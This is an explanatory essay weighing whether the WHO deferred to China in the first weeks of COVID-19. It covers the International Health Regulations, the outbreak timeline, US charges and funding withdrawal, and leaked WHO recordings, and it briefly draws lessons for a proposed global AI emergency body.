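# Did the WHO defer to China in early 2020? The dispute, the funding withdrawals, and what they suggest for a global AI emergency body

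## What WHO was allowed to do in January 2020, and what happened

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations health agency. In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, began seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia, which turned out to be caused by a new coronavirus and became known as COVID-19. Over the next two months, WHO's leaders publicly praised China's government while some WHO staff complained privately that China was withholding data. Critics say WHO deferred to a powerful member state. Defenders answer that WHO had no enforcement powers and therefore no other way to get information. The United States withdrew its funding over the dispute in 2020 and its membership in 2026.

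The dispute also bears on proposals for a global AI emergency body, which would receive reports of dangerous AI incidents, declare emergencies and coordinate the response. Such a body would face WHO's problem acutely if the incident began in the United States or China. The argument about WHO itself depends on what its rules allowed and on the order of events.

### Who governs WHO

WHO had 194 member states in 2020. They govern it through the World Health Assembly, which meets once a year and gives each state one vote, regardless of size. The Assembly sets the budget, adopts the rules and appoints the Director-General, who heads the staff. The Executive Board, on which 34 member states sit in rotation, nominates the candidates for Director-General. The Director-General in 2020 was Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former health and foreign minister of Ethiopia, whom the Assembly had elected in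 2017.

WHO's constitution forbids the Director-General and staff to take instructions from any government. But member governments decide whether he gets a second term, and they supply much of WHO's funding.

### The International Health Regulations

The binding rules on outbreaks stand in WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), or IHR for short. An older version dated from 1969. The Assembly called for a thorough revision in 1995, and the SARS epidemic of 2003, which another coronavirus caused, pushed the states to finish it. The new text came into force in 2007 and governed everything that WHO did in January 2020. (The states have since amended it. The changes took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025).)

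The procedure starts with the implicated state, meaning the state where an emergency begins and whose conduct is in question. Under Annex 1, local and provincial authorities must be able to pass urgent reports upward, and national authorities must be able to assess them within 48 hours. The national authorities use a flow chart with four questions: whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, Article 6 requires the state to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The 24 hours do not run from the first patient, so they do not start while a report is held up in a city health office.

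After notifying WHO, the state must keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information. Under Article 6, this includes, "where possible", case definitions, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the conditions that affect the spread. Article 7 applies the same duties to any unexpected or unusual event that may become an international emergency, whatever its origin.

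Article 9 lets WHO consider reports from other sources, such as newspapers or doctors' networks, without waiting for a notification. WHO must first assess these reports, and before acting on them it must consult the state and try to obtain verification. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours from WHO's request to send at least an acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information it has. WHO must also offer to work with the state to assess the danger, and may offer help with an on-site assessment.

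If a state does not accept WHO's offer of collaboration, Article 10 permits WHO to share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. WHO must still take the implicated state's views into account and keep encouraging it to accept the offer. The article does not clearly cover a state that accepts the offer and then sends little information or sends it late.

Article 11 deals with passing information on more generally. WHO must send all states, in confidence, what they need in order to respond to a risk. But there is a brake on information that the implicated state itself supplied by notifying or consulting WHO. Unless that state agrees, WHO may not make such information generally available to other states until one of several conditions holds:

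- the Director-General has declared an international emergency;
- WHO has confirmed international spread;
- there is evidence that control measures will probably fail, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the scale of travel and trade calls for international control measures at once.

Replies to a verification request under Article 10 are not listed among the information this restriction covers. WHO must always consult the state when it intends to share information. Once it has shared the state's information with other governments, it may also publish it, provided that other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account.

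WHO's formal alarm is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the IHR define as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether to declare one. Under Article 12, he first consults the state where the event is occurring. If they do not agree within 48 hours, he refers the question to the Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts he selects for the occasion. If they agree, he still asks the committee what to recommend. At least one member should be an expert nominated by that state. The state may present its views to the committee but may not seek a postponement to do so. Under Article 49, the committee only advises and the Director-General makes the final determination, so the state can argue its case at several points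 but cannot veto a declaration.

A declaration has limited legal effect. It lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which the IHR define as non-binding advice and which lapse after three months unless he extends them. Under Article 43, states may go further than WHO advises, for instance by refusing entry to travellers. If their measures significantly interfere with international traffic, they must explain why to WHO, which may ask them to reconsider.

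WHO cannot send experts into a country unless the government asks for them or accepts an offer, and it cannot compel a state to hand over data. Article 46 of the IHR obliges states to facilitate the transport of virus samples, but "subject to national law". The IHR contain no fine, suspension or other sanction for a late, false or missing notification. Two states that disagree over the rules must try to settle the dispute peacefully, and compulsory arbitration binds only those that have accepted it in writing. A dispute between WHO and a state goes to the Assembly, which is made up of member governments.

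### From the first reports to the word "pandemic"

Officials in Wuhan knew of the outbreak before WHO did. According to a 2024 chronology from Oxford University Press, Dr Zhang Jixian and her hospital reported seven unexplained pneumonia cases to the city and provincial health commissions on 29 December. The first three cases came from one family with no known connection to the Huanan Seafood Market, the early focus of suspicion. The next day, the city's commission sent emergency notices to the main hospitals, asking them to report cases and demanding secrecy. George Gao Fu, the head of China's national disease control centre, learned of the outbreak from social media late that evening.

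WHO has given two accounts of how it learned of the Wuhan cluster. In an April 2020 timeline, WHO (2020) wrote that Wuhan's health commission "reported" the cluster on 31 December. In June, WHO (2020) replaced it with a fuller timeline, *Listings of WHO's response to COVID-19*, which states more precisely that WHO's office in China picked up a statement from the commission's website and passed a translation to the regional office. On the same day, WHO's monitoring system also picked up a media report on ProMED, an outbreak alert service run by a society of infectious disease specialists. The difference matters under the IHR because Article 6 covers events that a state reports to WHO, while Articles 9 and 10 cover information that WHO finds elsewhere and asks the state about. The June timeline mentions no notification from China before WHO asked about the cluster.

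WHO's timeline dates its request for verification to 1 January. *COVID-19 and China* (2020), a chronology by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, dates the start to 31 December, when WHO headquarters saw the ProMED post and told the China office to seek verification. WHO's representative in China wrote again on 2 January, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. Article 10 allows 24 hours for an initial reply or acknowledgement. WHO's timeline doesn't give the times of these exchanges or mention an acknowledgement before 3 January, so the exact delay is unclear, but on those dates the information came late.

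The table follows the June timeline, with additions from *How an outbreak became a pandemic* by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The Independent Panel reviewed the early response and reported in May 2021.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's China office finds Wuhan's statement on cases of "viral pneumonia" | WHO |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information | WHO |
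| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has almost the entire genome of the virus | Independent Panel |
| 3 January | Chinese officials give WHO information on the cluster | WHO |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all member states and issues its first public outbreak report | WHO |
| 9 January | WHO reports China's finding that a novel coronavirus is the cause | WHO |
| 11 January | A draft genome becomes available to researchers worldwide | Independent Panel |
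| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China | WHO |
| 19 January | WHO's regional office tweets that there is evidence of limited human-to-human transmission | WHO |
| 20 January | Chinese national television carries confirmation of human-to-human transmission | Independent Panel |
| 20–21 January | A first WHO mission visits Wuhan | WHO |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee meets and divides; Tedros declares no emergency | WHO |
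| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown | Independent Panel |
| 28 January | Tedros meets President Xi Jinping in Beijing | WHO |
| 30 January | The committee meets again and Tedros declares a PHEIC | WHO |
| 9 February | China gives final sign-off for the WHO-China Joint Mission | WHO |
| 16 February | The Joint Mission begins its work | WHO |
| 28 February | WHO issues the Joint Mission's report | WHO |
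| 11 March | WHO characterises COVID-19 as a pandemic | WHO |

Some of these lines leave out details that matter to the later dispute. A near-complete genome existed in Wuhan nine days before the draft was published. WHO also sent two messages about human-to-human transmission on 14 January. At a press briefing it said that limited transmission between people was "certainly possible". On Twitter it relayed the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding of "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". The two statements are consistent, but someone who saw only the tweet would have been less worried than a reporter at the briefing. By 21 January the regional office considered it "now very clear" that at least some transmission between people had occurred, citing infections among health workers.

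Later research suggests that the virus had been passing between people for weeks by mid-January. The Independent Panel cites two studies that traced only 55% to 66% of the early laboratory-confirmed cases to the seafood market, and it considers human-to-human transmission in December very likely. Those studies were not yet available in mid-January, but investigators already knew that a substantial minority of patients had no confirmed exposure to the market.

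Some governments acted sooner than WHO advised. Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced by 1 January that they would screen incoming travellers. WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. On 31 January, the day after WHO declared the PHEIC, President Trump suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in mainland China during the previous 14 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Emergency Committee had 15 members. On 22 January they had too little information to reach a conclusion, so Tedros asked them to continue the next day, when they split evenly. He accepted the outcome and did not declare an emergency. A week later, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China and transmission between people in four of them, the committee advised declaring an emergency and he did so immediately. Article 49 allowed him to reject the committee's advice both times.

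The Joint Mission took longer to arrange. Tedros and Xi agreed in Beijing on 28 January that an international team should come to China. China gave its final approval on 9 February, and WHO sent an advance party that day. The full team started on 16 February, 19 days after the agreement. Its 25 members came from China, seven other countries and WHO. A senior adviser to Tedros led the team, with the head of the COVID-19 expert panel at China's National Health Commission as co-lead. The team visited Beijing, Guangdong, Sichuan and Wuhan.

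The word "pandemic" has no legal effect under the International Health Regulations (2005). WHO first used it for COVID-19 on 11 March, when there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries, because it was alarmed by both the spread of the disease and governments' inaction. It had declared a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alert under the regulations, 41 days earlier.

### What counts as deference

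Deference here means withholding, softening or delaying a warning or criticism out of regard for a member state's wishes, when the evidence alone justified a stronger or earlier statement. By this definition, WHO did not defer if it made a good-faith mistake in reading thin data, or if it chose cautious words when the data supported nothing stronger, even if those words pleased Beijing.

The IHR complicate the test because they require WHO to show the implicated state some regard. WHO asked China about the Wuhan cluster before acting on press reports, as Article 9 requires. It could have deferred to China where the rules left it a choice: whether to share information over a state's objection, when to declare a PHEIC, and how to describe a government's conduct in public.

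WHO could have deferred to China by delaying a warning, by praising the government without good reason, or by accepting its terms for access. Each charge needs its own evidence, because WHO may have done one of these things and not the others.

To show that WHO delayed a warning, a critic has to compare what its officials knew on a given day with what they told other governments and the public that day. Facts that emerged only in March, or in studies a year later, are irrelevant to that comparison. The critic also has to account for Article 11's limits on sharing information that a state has supplied.

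No article of the IHR requires WHO to praise a government or forbids it from doing so. WHO's praise of China should instead be judged by whether the officials who gave it had grounds to believe what they were saying. The praise matters because a health ministry that hears WHO commend a country's openness may reasonably infer that the country's case numbers are complete.

The terms WHO accepted for access are the hardest to judge. WHO has no right of entry and can visit an outbreak only on conditions the host accepts, so agreeing to conditions in February 2020 does not in itself show that it deferred to China. The accusation is credible if WHO could have had better terms and did not press for them, or if it accepted limits on what its team could see and then published the findings without clearly stating those limits.

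## The case that WHO deferred to China

Critics object to five things WHO did, or allegedly did, in the first weeks of the outbreak. It passed on a reassuring Chinese finding about transmission, disregarded an email from Taiwan, praised China's openness and advised against travel restrictions. One magazine also reported that Xi asked Tedros to delay raising the alarm. The best-known statement of the case is Trump's (2020) letter to Tedros of 18 May 2020, in which he accused WHO of an "alarming lack of independence" from China. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

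### The tweet of 14 January

Critics of the tweet say that WHO's own specialist did not share its reassurance. The tweet passed on China's preliminary finding of "no clear evidence" that people were infecting each other. At a briefing in Geneva that day, Maria Van Kerkhove, who ran WHO's emerging diseases unit and later became its technical lead on COVID-19, called limited transmission "certainly possible". She also told reporters that WHO was still waiting for the results of investigations, according to the record kept by UNOG (2020), the United Nations office in Geneva. Both statements were made publicly on the same day, so this criticism does not rely on hindsight.

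WHO's defenders reply that it described the finding as preliminary and attributed it to China, and that it gave the warning to the press, which published it. According to *WHO Warns Of 'Limited' Human-To-Human Transmission Of New Coronavirus In China*, a digest from the American health policy organisation KFF, Reuters reported that day that WHO was alerting hospitals everywhere and saw potential for wider spread. Reuters went further than Van Kerkhove had, stating that limited transmission had already occurred. An agency trying to hide the possibility is unlikely to have let its specialist raise it with reporters in Geneva.

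But Van Kerkhove's remarks were also more reassuring than the phrase "certainly possible" suggests. Dawn's *WHO tells hospitals to watch for coronavirus* quotes her more fully, including her statement that it was "very clear right now" that there was no sustained transmission. WHO knew that Chinese investigators had reported none among 41 confirmed cases, but it could not have known that there was none. Its mistake that day, in both the briefing and the tweet, looks like too much trust in Chinese data. That is a fault in a health agency, but it amounts to deference only if WHO trusted the data, or left out the caveat, to please China, and neither statement shows that it did.

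Trump overstated the charge when he wrote that WHO had reaffirmed a Chinese claim that the virus "could not be transmitted between humans". WHO had tweeted that there was no clear evidence of such transmission, which is different from ruling it out. Trump also wrote that the tweet contradicted "censored reports from Wuhan", but that counts against WHO only if it had received those reports.

### Taiwan's email of 31 December

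Taiwan is not a member of WHO, because China claims the island and says it has no right to join. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) emailed WHO's contact point for the IHR about the pneumonia in Wuhan. Trump wrote that the Taiwanese authorities had in this email given WHO information "indicating human-to-human transmission of a new virus", and that WHO had kept it from the world, "probably for political reasons". His government had already complained in April that WHO had withheld Taiwan's information (Malay Mail, 2020).

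NPR's *Fact-Checking And Assessing Trump's Letter Of Rebuke To WHO* (2020) reprints the short email. Taiwan CDC wrote that, according to news sources, Wuhan had at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia. It added that the local health authorities had told the media they did not believe the disease was SARS, that laboratories were still examining the samples, and that "cases have been isolated for treatment". It asked WHO for any relevant information. The email did not mention transmission between people.

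Taiwan argues that public health professionals should have read its email as a warning of possible contagion. *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (Taiwan CDC, 2020), a statement of 11 April, explains that people in China commonly use "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS, which spreads between people. The agency said it had deliberately mentioned the isolation of patients so that professionals would recognise a real possibility of contagion, but could not assert more because it had no cases of its own. Taiwan's health minister, Chen Shih-chung, asked what would count as a warning if those words did not (Taipei Times, 2020). On the day of the email, Taiwan began screening passengers from Wuhan before letting them off the plane, which supports the claim that its officials were worried. Taiwan CDC complained that WHO's contact point replied only that it had forwarded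 the information to expert colleagues.

WHO says it learned nothing new from the email. Michael Ryan, who headed its emergencies programme, said that Taiwan had referred only to what the news media had already reported, and Tedros said that other countries had also asked for clarification, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Taiwan's own account fits this. TIME reports that the Taiwan CDC's media monitoring unit learned of the outbreak from social media posts that morning. WHO's China office found the Wuhan health commission's public statement the same day.

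Isolation of patients is also weaker evidence than Taiwan claimed. Taiwan's foreign ministry tweeted that treatment in isolation "means human-to-human transmission", The Hindu reported, but hospitals isolate patients with an unidentified pneumonia as a precaution. Isolation suggests that the doctors feared contagion, but doesn't show whether they had seen any. Taiwan also asked China's disease control centre about the cases. The centre replied that evening with the Wuhan commission's announcement, in which investigators reported no obvious infections between people or among medical staff, according to a log kept by Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2019).

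Taiwan News, citing the Liberty Times, reported a stronger claim, that Taiwan CDC had asked WHO to verify reports of human-to-human transmission. The published email contains no such request, and Taiwan's health authorities told NPR that they had not officially reported such transmission to WHO by 31 December. The text of the email therefore does not support Trump's charge.

Taiwan has a better complaint about its exclusion from WHO. At the Executive Board on 3 February, Eswatini's representative protested that WHO kept Taiwanese experts out of technical meetings and left 23 million people vulnerable. China's representative dismissed claims of such a gap as "lies and excuses", according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Head Praises China Response To Coronavirus Emergency*. WHO says that only the Assembly can decide who belongs. It also says that its alert of 5 January went out through a network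 that includes Taiwan, according to *WHO pushes back on accusations as COVID-19 remakes Ramadan*, from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. The exclusion does reflect China's wishes, but only the member governments can end it, not Tedros or his staff.

### The Beijing visit and the praise that followed

Tedros, Ryan and WHO's regional director, Takeshi Kasai, met Xi in Beijing on 28 January. In WHO's press release, Tedros expressed appreciation for China's seriousness and "the transparency they have demonstrated", citing its sharing of data and the virus's genome (reproduced in United Nations in China, *WHO, China Leaders Discuss Next Steps in Battle against Coronavirus Outbreak*). The next day in Geneva he said that China deserved the world's gratitude and respect, which Chinese state media repeated (People's Daily Online, *China deserves "gratitude and respect" for efforts to fight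 virus outbreak*, 2020).

He went further on 30 January, in his speech declaring the PHEIC. Tedros (2020), in *World Health Organization International Public Health Emergency Declaration for Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, called the speed with which China had detected the outbreak and sequenced and shared the genome "very impressive, and beyond words". He said that China was "setting a new standard for outbreak response", that this was no exaggeration, and that he had come back from Beijing "in absolutely no doubt" about its commitment to transparency. He also said twice that the declaration was not a vote of no confidence in China.

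There was already public evidence against the claim of "transparency". On 27 January, the day before the meeting with Xi, Wuhan's mayor admitted that information had not come out quickly enough, according to a Guardian story that KFF's *WHO DG In China To Meet With Health Officials Regarding Coronavirus Outbreak* summarises. WHO staff had also complained among themselves that China was withholding data. Trump wrote in his letter that China had by then silenced or punished several doctors and restricted what its institutions could publish, and that Tedros had mentioned none of it. The Wall Street Journal, in a report that KFF excerpts, called the praise "a public boost" for a government criticised for its lack of openness.

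The most damaging evidence concerns why Tedros praised China. The Japan Times (2020) reported that after he returned from Beijing, several advisers urged him to use less effusive language because they worried about how outsiders would see him. It said he refused, partly because he wanted to secure China's cooperation. If this is right, WHO's head chose his public words partly to suit China, which is close to the definition of deference. However, the account of the advice and the refusal rests on one unnamed person familiar with the discussions. The newspaper also reported that Chinese leaders' knowledge and efforts had impressed Tedros, so he may have believed most of what he said even if he also wanted to please his hosts.

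His defenders point out that in return, China agreed during the visit to receive a team of international experts and discussed sharing biological samples. They also note that WHO issued warnings along with the praise, and that Tedros gave his strongest warning in the speech where he praised China most. WHO's release of 28 January described the case numbers as "deeply concerning" and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how far the virus had spread within China.

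Others praised China too. In its advice of 30 January, the Emergency Committee welcomed China's "commitment to transparency" (UNFPA China, 2020), and most members of the Executive Board praised China a few days later. Trump himself tweeted on 24 January that the United States "greatly appreciates their efforts and transparency" and thanked Xi on behalf of the American people. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, pointed this out when NPR asked him about the letter.

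The tweet makes Trump's indignation hard to take at face value, but it does little to defend WHO. Governments rely on WHO for an independent judgement of an outbreak, and a president's diplomatic courtesies do not lower that standard. Tedros had good grounds to admire the scale of China's containment effort and the speed of its laboratories. He had much weaker grounds to vouch unreservedly for China's transparency after its late replies to WHO and the mayor's admission. He was still vouching for it in mid-February, even while confirming that China had delayed approving WHO's expert team, according to Lau's *Coronavirus* in the South China Morning Post.

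### The advice against travel restrictions

In his 30 January speech, Tedros said there was no reason for measures that "unnecessarily interfere with international travel and trade", and that WHO did not recommend limiting movement. He repeated this to the Executive Board on 3 February, when there were more than 17,000 cases. A WHO official told Health Policy Watch that the agency had asked some countries to justify their restrictions on public health grounds.

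Tedros praised China for sealing off Wuhan, then discouraged other countries from closing their borders to people coming from China, which critics see as a double standard. Trump wrote that more than five million people had left Wuhan before the lockdown, many of them bound for other countries, and that China was pressing governments to lift their travel bans while Tedros was arguing against such bans. The figures Tedros gave on 30 January also support the critics' case. Only 98 of the 7,834 confirmed cases were outside China, and border controls have the best chance of working while nearly all known cases are in one country.

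WHO's defenders reply that it would have given the same advice against travel restrictions about almost any country. It had long held that such restrictions are generally ineffective and can backfire, and the IHR require states to avoid unnecessary ones. The usual reasoning is that a government will be slower to report the next outbreak if it expects to lose trade and flights. On this view, Tedros could consistently favour stopping movement at the source and oppose blanket bans elsewhere.

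A precedent weakens this defence. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, as Trump reminded Tedros, WHO under Gro Harlem Brundtland advised travellers to stay away from southern China. WHO's general scepticism about travel measures did not prevent that advice, and Tedros could have issued something similar as a temporary recommendation in 2020. His decision not to do so suited China, but it also followed WHO's standing policy, so on its own it is poor evidence that he acted for China's sake.

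Two of Trump's supporting claims are weak. He quoted Tedros as telling the world that spread outside China was "minimal and slow". In the fuller quotation in Health Policy Watch, Tedros said that spread elsewhere would be minimal and slow if countries invested in fighting the virus at its source, though "it can get even worse". Trump also wrote that other governments had delayed restrictions because they relied on Tedros's comments. Some may have, but by 3 February countries across Europe, Asia and North America had already severely tightened their rules, against WHO's advice.

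### The alleged request from Xi

The most serious allegation is also the least well supported. On 8 May 2020 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Xi had telephoned Tedros on 21 January. The Washington Examiner's *WHO denies coronavirus cover-up phone call between Xi Jinping and Dr. Tedros* quotes the report as saying that Xi wanted Tedros to delay any pandemic warning and "hold back information" about human-to-human transmission. Der Spiegel attributed the claim to the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, and also reported the agency's estimate that the world had lost four to six weeks because of China's secrecy.

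The BND declined to comment. WHO called the report "unfounded and untrue" the day after it appeared and said that Tedros and Xi had never spoken by phone, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC10, *WHO denies report of pressure from China to withhold coronavirus info* (2020). WHO's denial is unusually specific, since a record of a single call would disprove it. The evidence for the call is one magazine's account of what an intelligence service believed, without a transcript or a named witness.

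Only part of the allegation fits the dates. Chinese state television had broadcast confirmation of human-to-human transmission on 20 January, so a request on the 21st to withhold that information would have come too late. A request to delay an alarm fits better, because the Emergency Committee first met on 22 January and Tedros decided on the 23rd not to declare an emergency. But the committee was evenly divided, which explains his decision without any call from Beijing. Although the allegation is unproven, Trump built an accusation on it, writing that Xi had "reportedly pressured" Tedros and then, without the qualifier, that Tedros "gave in to this pressure the next day".

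### What the United States charged

Trump had suspended payments to WHO on 14 April 2020. In the letter five weeks later, he gave it 30 days to commit to "major substantive improvements", or he would make the freeze permanent and reconsider US membership. He did not specify the improvements. In comments to NPR, Kelley Lee, a professor of global health at Simon Fraser University in Canada, asked what his administration wanted WHO to do.

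Trump based some of his charges on WHO's own published words, including the tweet, the praise for China, the travel advice and a statement of 3 March. In that statement, WHO cited Chinese data that only 1% of reported cases had no symptoms, and concluded that COVID-19 spread less efficiently than influenza. Trump noted that experts with data from Japan and South Korea disputed this. The statement is a more serious example than the tweet because WHO used the Chinese figures to support its own conclusion.

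Like the charge about Taiwan, other charges conflict with the evidence. Trump wrote that WHO had ignored reports from early December or before, including some in The Lancet, a medical journal. The Lancet replied that this was "factually incorrect", since it had published its first papers on the virus on 24 January. Trump also wrote that Dr Zhang Jixian had told the Chinese authorities in late December that a new coronavirus had infected about 180 patients. According to the chronology from Oxford University Press, her hospital reported seven cases of unexplained pneumonia.

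Other charges are sound but concern China. Gostin estimated that China notified WHO two to six weeks late, and he agreed that it was slow to share biological samples. He told NPR that these were valid criticisms of China "but not the World Health Organization".

The rest of the case is inference about motive. Trump wrote that the agency had failed to press China to admit WHO's expert team sooner, and had stayed silent when China closed the laboratory of Zhang Yongzhen, the scientist who published the genome. WHO's public silence is documented, but it does not show what WHO officials said to Chinese officials in private. An agency that relies on quiet persuasion would be silent in public whatever it said in private. The best evidence that Tedros chose his words to please Beijing is still the unnamed source in The Japan Times.

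Trump and some of his supporters also accused WHO of withholding information from the United States. According to CIDRAP, Ryan answered in April 2020 that about 15 American officials were working inside WHO's operations in Geneva, two of them permanently, and Tedros said that WHO had hidden nothing from the United States since the first day. Ryan did not say how many of the 15 had been there in January, so his figure is weaker evidence of an American presence in the first weeks than in April. WHO had also issued a public alert on 5 January.

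Republicans in Congress took up the accusation. In September 2020, their staff on the House Foreign Affairs Committee argued that WHO had enabled a Chinese cover-up. In December 2024, the Republican-led House subcommittee on the pandemic concluded that WHO had given in to pressure from the Chinese Communist Party.

The US government restated its case on 22 January 2026, when it completed its exit from WHO. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) charged that WHO had declared both the emergency and the pandemic too late, losing "critical weeks". It accused WHO's leaders of praising China despite evidence that China had under-reported cases and suppressed information. It also charged that WHO had played down the risk of transmission by people without symptoms, had been slow to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and had failed to reform itself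 afterwards. Finally, HHS charged that WHO's later report on the origins of the virus rejected the possibility that scientists had created it, even though China had refused to hand over relevant data.

HHS made a more careful case than the 2020 letter did. It did not mention Taiwan's email, The Lancet, the travel advice or a call from Xi. It kept the charge about praise, which has the best support of the five, and put the charge of delay first. The charge of delay depends on what the Emergency Committee knew in late January and on whether an earlier declaration would have changed what governments did.

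## The case that WHO did what its powers allowed

WHO's defenders say Tedros flattered China because WHO needed data that only China could supply and had little to offer in return except public thanks. Much of their evidence comes from *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (Associated Press, 2020), an investigation published two weeks after Trump's letter. Its reporters had obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings from January 2020.

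### What WHO officials said in private

On 3 January, China answered WHO's first request for information by reporting 44 cases and no deaths, but little else. In the following week, Van Kerkhove told colleagues that they had "very minimal information", not enough for proper planning. Gauden Galea, the head of WHO's China office, said that Chinese officials were passing on news "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. He said WHO had asked formally and informally for more data on the patients, but "when asked for specifics, we could get nothing".

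On 8 January, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese scientists had found a new coronavirus, something China had not told WHO. Thomas Grein, head of WHO's acute events team, said the agency looked "doubly, incredibly stupid". Ryan complained that two to three weeks into the outbreak, WHO had no laboratory diagnosis, no breakdown of patients by age, sex or place, and no epidemic curve (a graph of cases over time). He wanted to "shift gears" and put more pressure on China, because he remembered having to chase it for updates during SARS too. He also predicted "a lot of finger-pointing at WHO" if things went badly.

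These conversations are hard to reconcile with the charge that WHO colluded with China. Officials helping to hide an outbreak would have had no reason to complain to one another that they could not see it. China also wanted to approve information before WHO passed it to other countries. Galea refused, telling colleagues that agreeing would be "not respectful of our responsibilities".

WHO would not discuss the quotations without the audio or transcripts, which the Associated Press withheld to protect its sources. The Associated Press later shared some of the recordings with the American documentary series FRONTLINE. *China's COVID Secrets* (2021), a FRONTLINE film, plays audio of Ryan and Van Kerkhove making several of these remarks. That leaves little doubt that the tapes are genuine, although journalists chose the extracts.

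### How China held back the genome

Laboratories abroad needed the virus's genome to build tests and to confirm that a patient had the same virus as the patients in Wuhan. Chinese laboratories had the genome long before they published it. On 24 December, doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital sent a patient's sample to a private company, Vision Medicals, which had pieced together most of the genome by the 27th. The company told officials in Wuhan and the state-run Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences that the virus resembled SARS.

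A nearly complete sequence even reached the United States that month. Lili Ren, a virologist at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, uploaded it to GenBank, a US government database, on 28 December, as Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee disclosed in *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*. GenBank did not publish it. The US National Institutes of Health said the submission was incomplete and lacked information required for publication, according to the American broadcaster VOA.

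By 2 January, Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the virus's genome. On 3 January, China's National Health Commission confidentially ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to designated institutes, and forbade them to publish anything about the virus without permission. China's disease control centre had its own sequence by then, and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences completed another just after midnight on 5 January.

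Later that night, Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai also finished a sequence. Zhang submitted it to GenBank, where it awaited review. His centre warned the Commission that the virus was probably spreading through the air passages and recommended precautions in public places. The order prevented him from telling anyone else.

Chinese state media announced the new coronavirus only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and the announcement did not include the genome. A sick traveller from Wuhan had arrived in Bangkok on 8 January. By the 9th, the virologist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee had sequenced part of the traveller's virus. She spent the next day searching for a match but found none, because China had published no sequence to compare it with.

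On 11 January, Edward Holmes, an Australian virologist who worked with Zhang, telephoned him and urged him to release the sequence immediately. Zhang agreed and sent him the file, which Holmes posted on an open website that day with help from a colleague in Edinburgh. Supaporn found a 100% match. The three state laboratories published their own sequences the next day, and German scientists released a design for a test on 13 January.

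The Associated Press reported in 2020 that the authorities had temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory the day after he published. *Toxic*, a later Associated Press investigation, dated the order to 6 January, the day after his warning. If the later date is right, the authorities acted against Zhang before he published, possibly because of that warning.

Some of the delay has innocent explanations. The Commission said that it was concerned about laboratory safety and wanted four laboratories to reach the same result. Peter Daszak, whose organisation EcoHealth Alliance had funded work at the Wuhan Institute, argued that publishing a wrong answer would have been worse than waiting, and some Chinese scientists had at first blamed SARS on chlamydia. But his argument is weaker from 5 January, by which time three state laboratories had the sequence. Several people told the Associated Press that researchers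 at the disease control centre also wanted to publish first and take the credit. About 600 people caught the virus during the week that followed, roughly tripling the total.

WHO did not have the genome during those days and did not know about every sequence. Ryan argued in meetings that China should share the genetic material immediately because other countries would otherwise have to "reinvent the wheel". WHO was a victim of that delay, but it was responsible for its later decision to thank the Chinese government repeatedly for sharing the genome "immediately".

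### Praise as the price of information

The main argument in WHO's defence is about its limited powers. WHO cannot enter a country uninvited or punish one that withholds data, so it gets only what a government chooses to give. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021) argues that withholding information can be rational because disclosure is costly. During SARS, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests. After the 2009 flu outbreak, Mexico's exports of chilled and fresh pork to Japan fell by more than 60%. A public rebuke from WHO would raise those costs further, while praise gives a government some credit for coming forward.

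The Associated Press reported that WHO officials debated how to press China for data without angering its authorities, because they feared losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble. Ali Mokdad, a health researcher at the University of Washington, believed that faster action by China and WHO would have saved lives, but he thought confrontation might have left WHO with no information.

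The recordings lend some support to the unnamed source in The Japan Times who said that Tedros insisted on warm language partly to secure China's cooperation. The Associated Press, working from different material, concluded that WHO praised China to coax more data out of it. But this is the reporters' inference, and no official says so outright in the January remarks they published.

If the inference is right, it explains WHO's deference rather than disproving it. An official who keeps quiet about a government's secrecy to stay on good terms with it is still deferring to it. He may be right to do so if the information he obtains protects more people than criticism would have. Supporters of this defence therefore have to show that the praise got WHO something it would not otherwise have had.

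### The states that designed WHO

Some international lawyers blame the member states, who wrote WHO's rules, withheld stronger powers and earmarked much of its funding. Benvenisti (2020), in *The WHO—Destined to Fail?*, argues that WHO's founders mistook global health for a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by following the same plan and mainly needs to know what it is. But a state that reports an outbreak may lose by doing so while its neighbours gain. Benvenisti concludes that the task requires a governing authority with intrusive powers, which WHO lacks.

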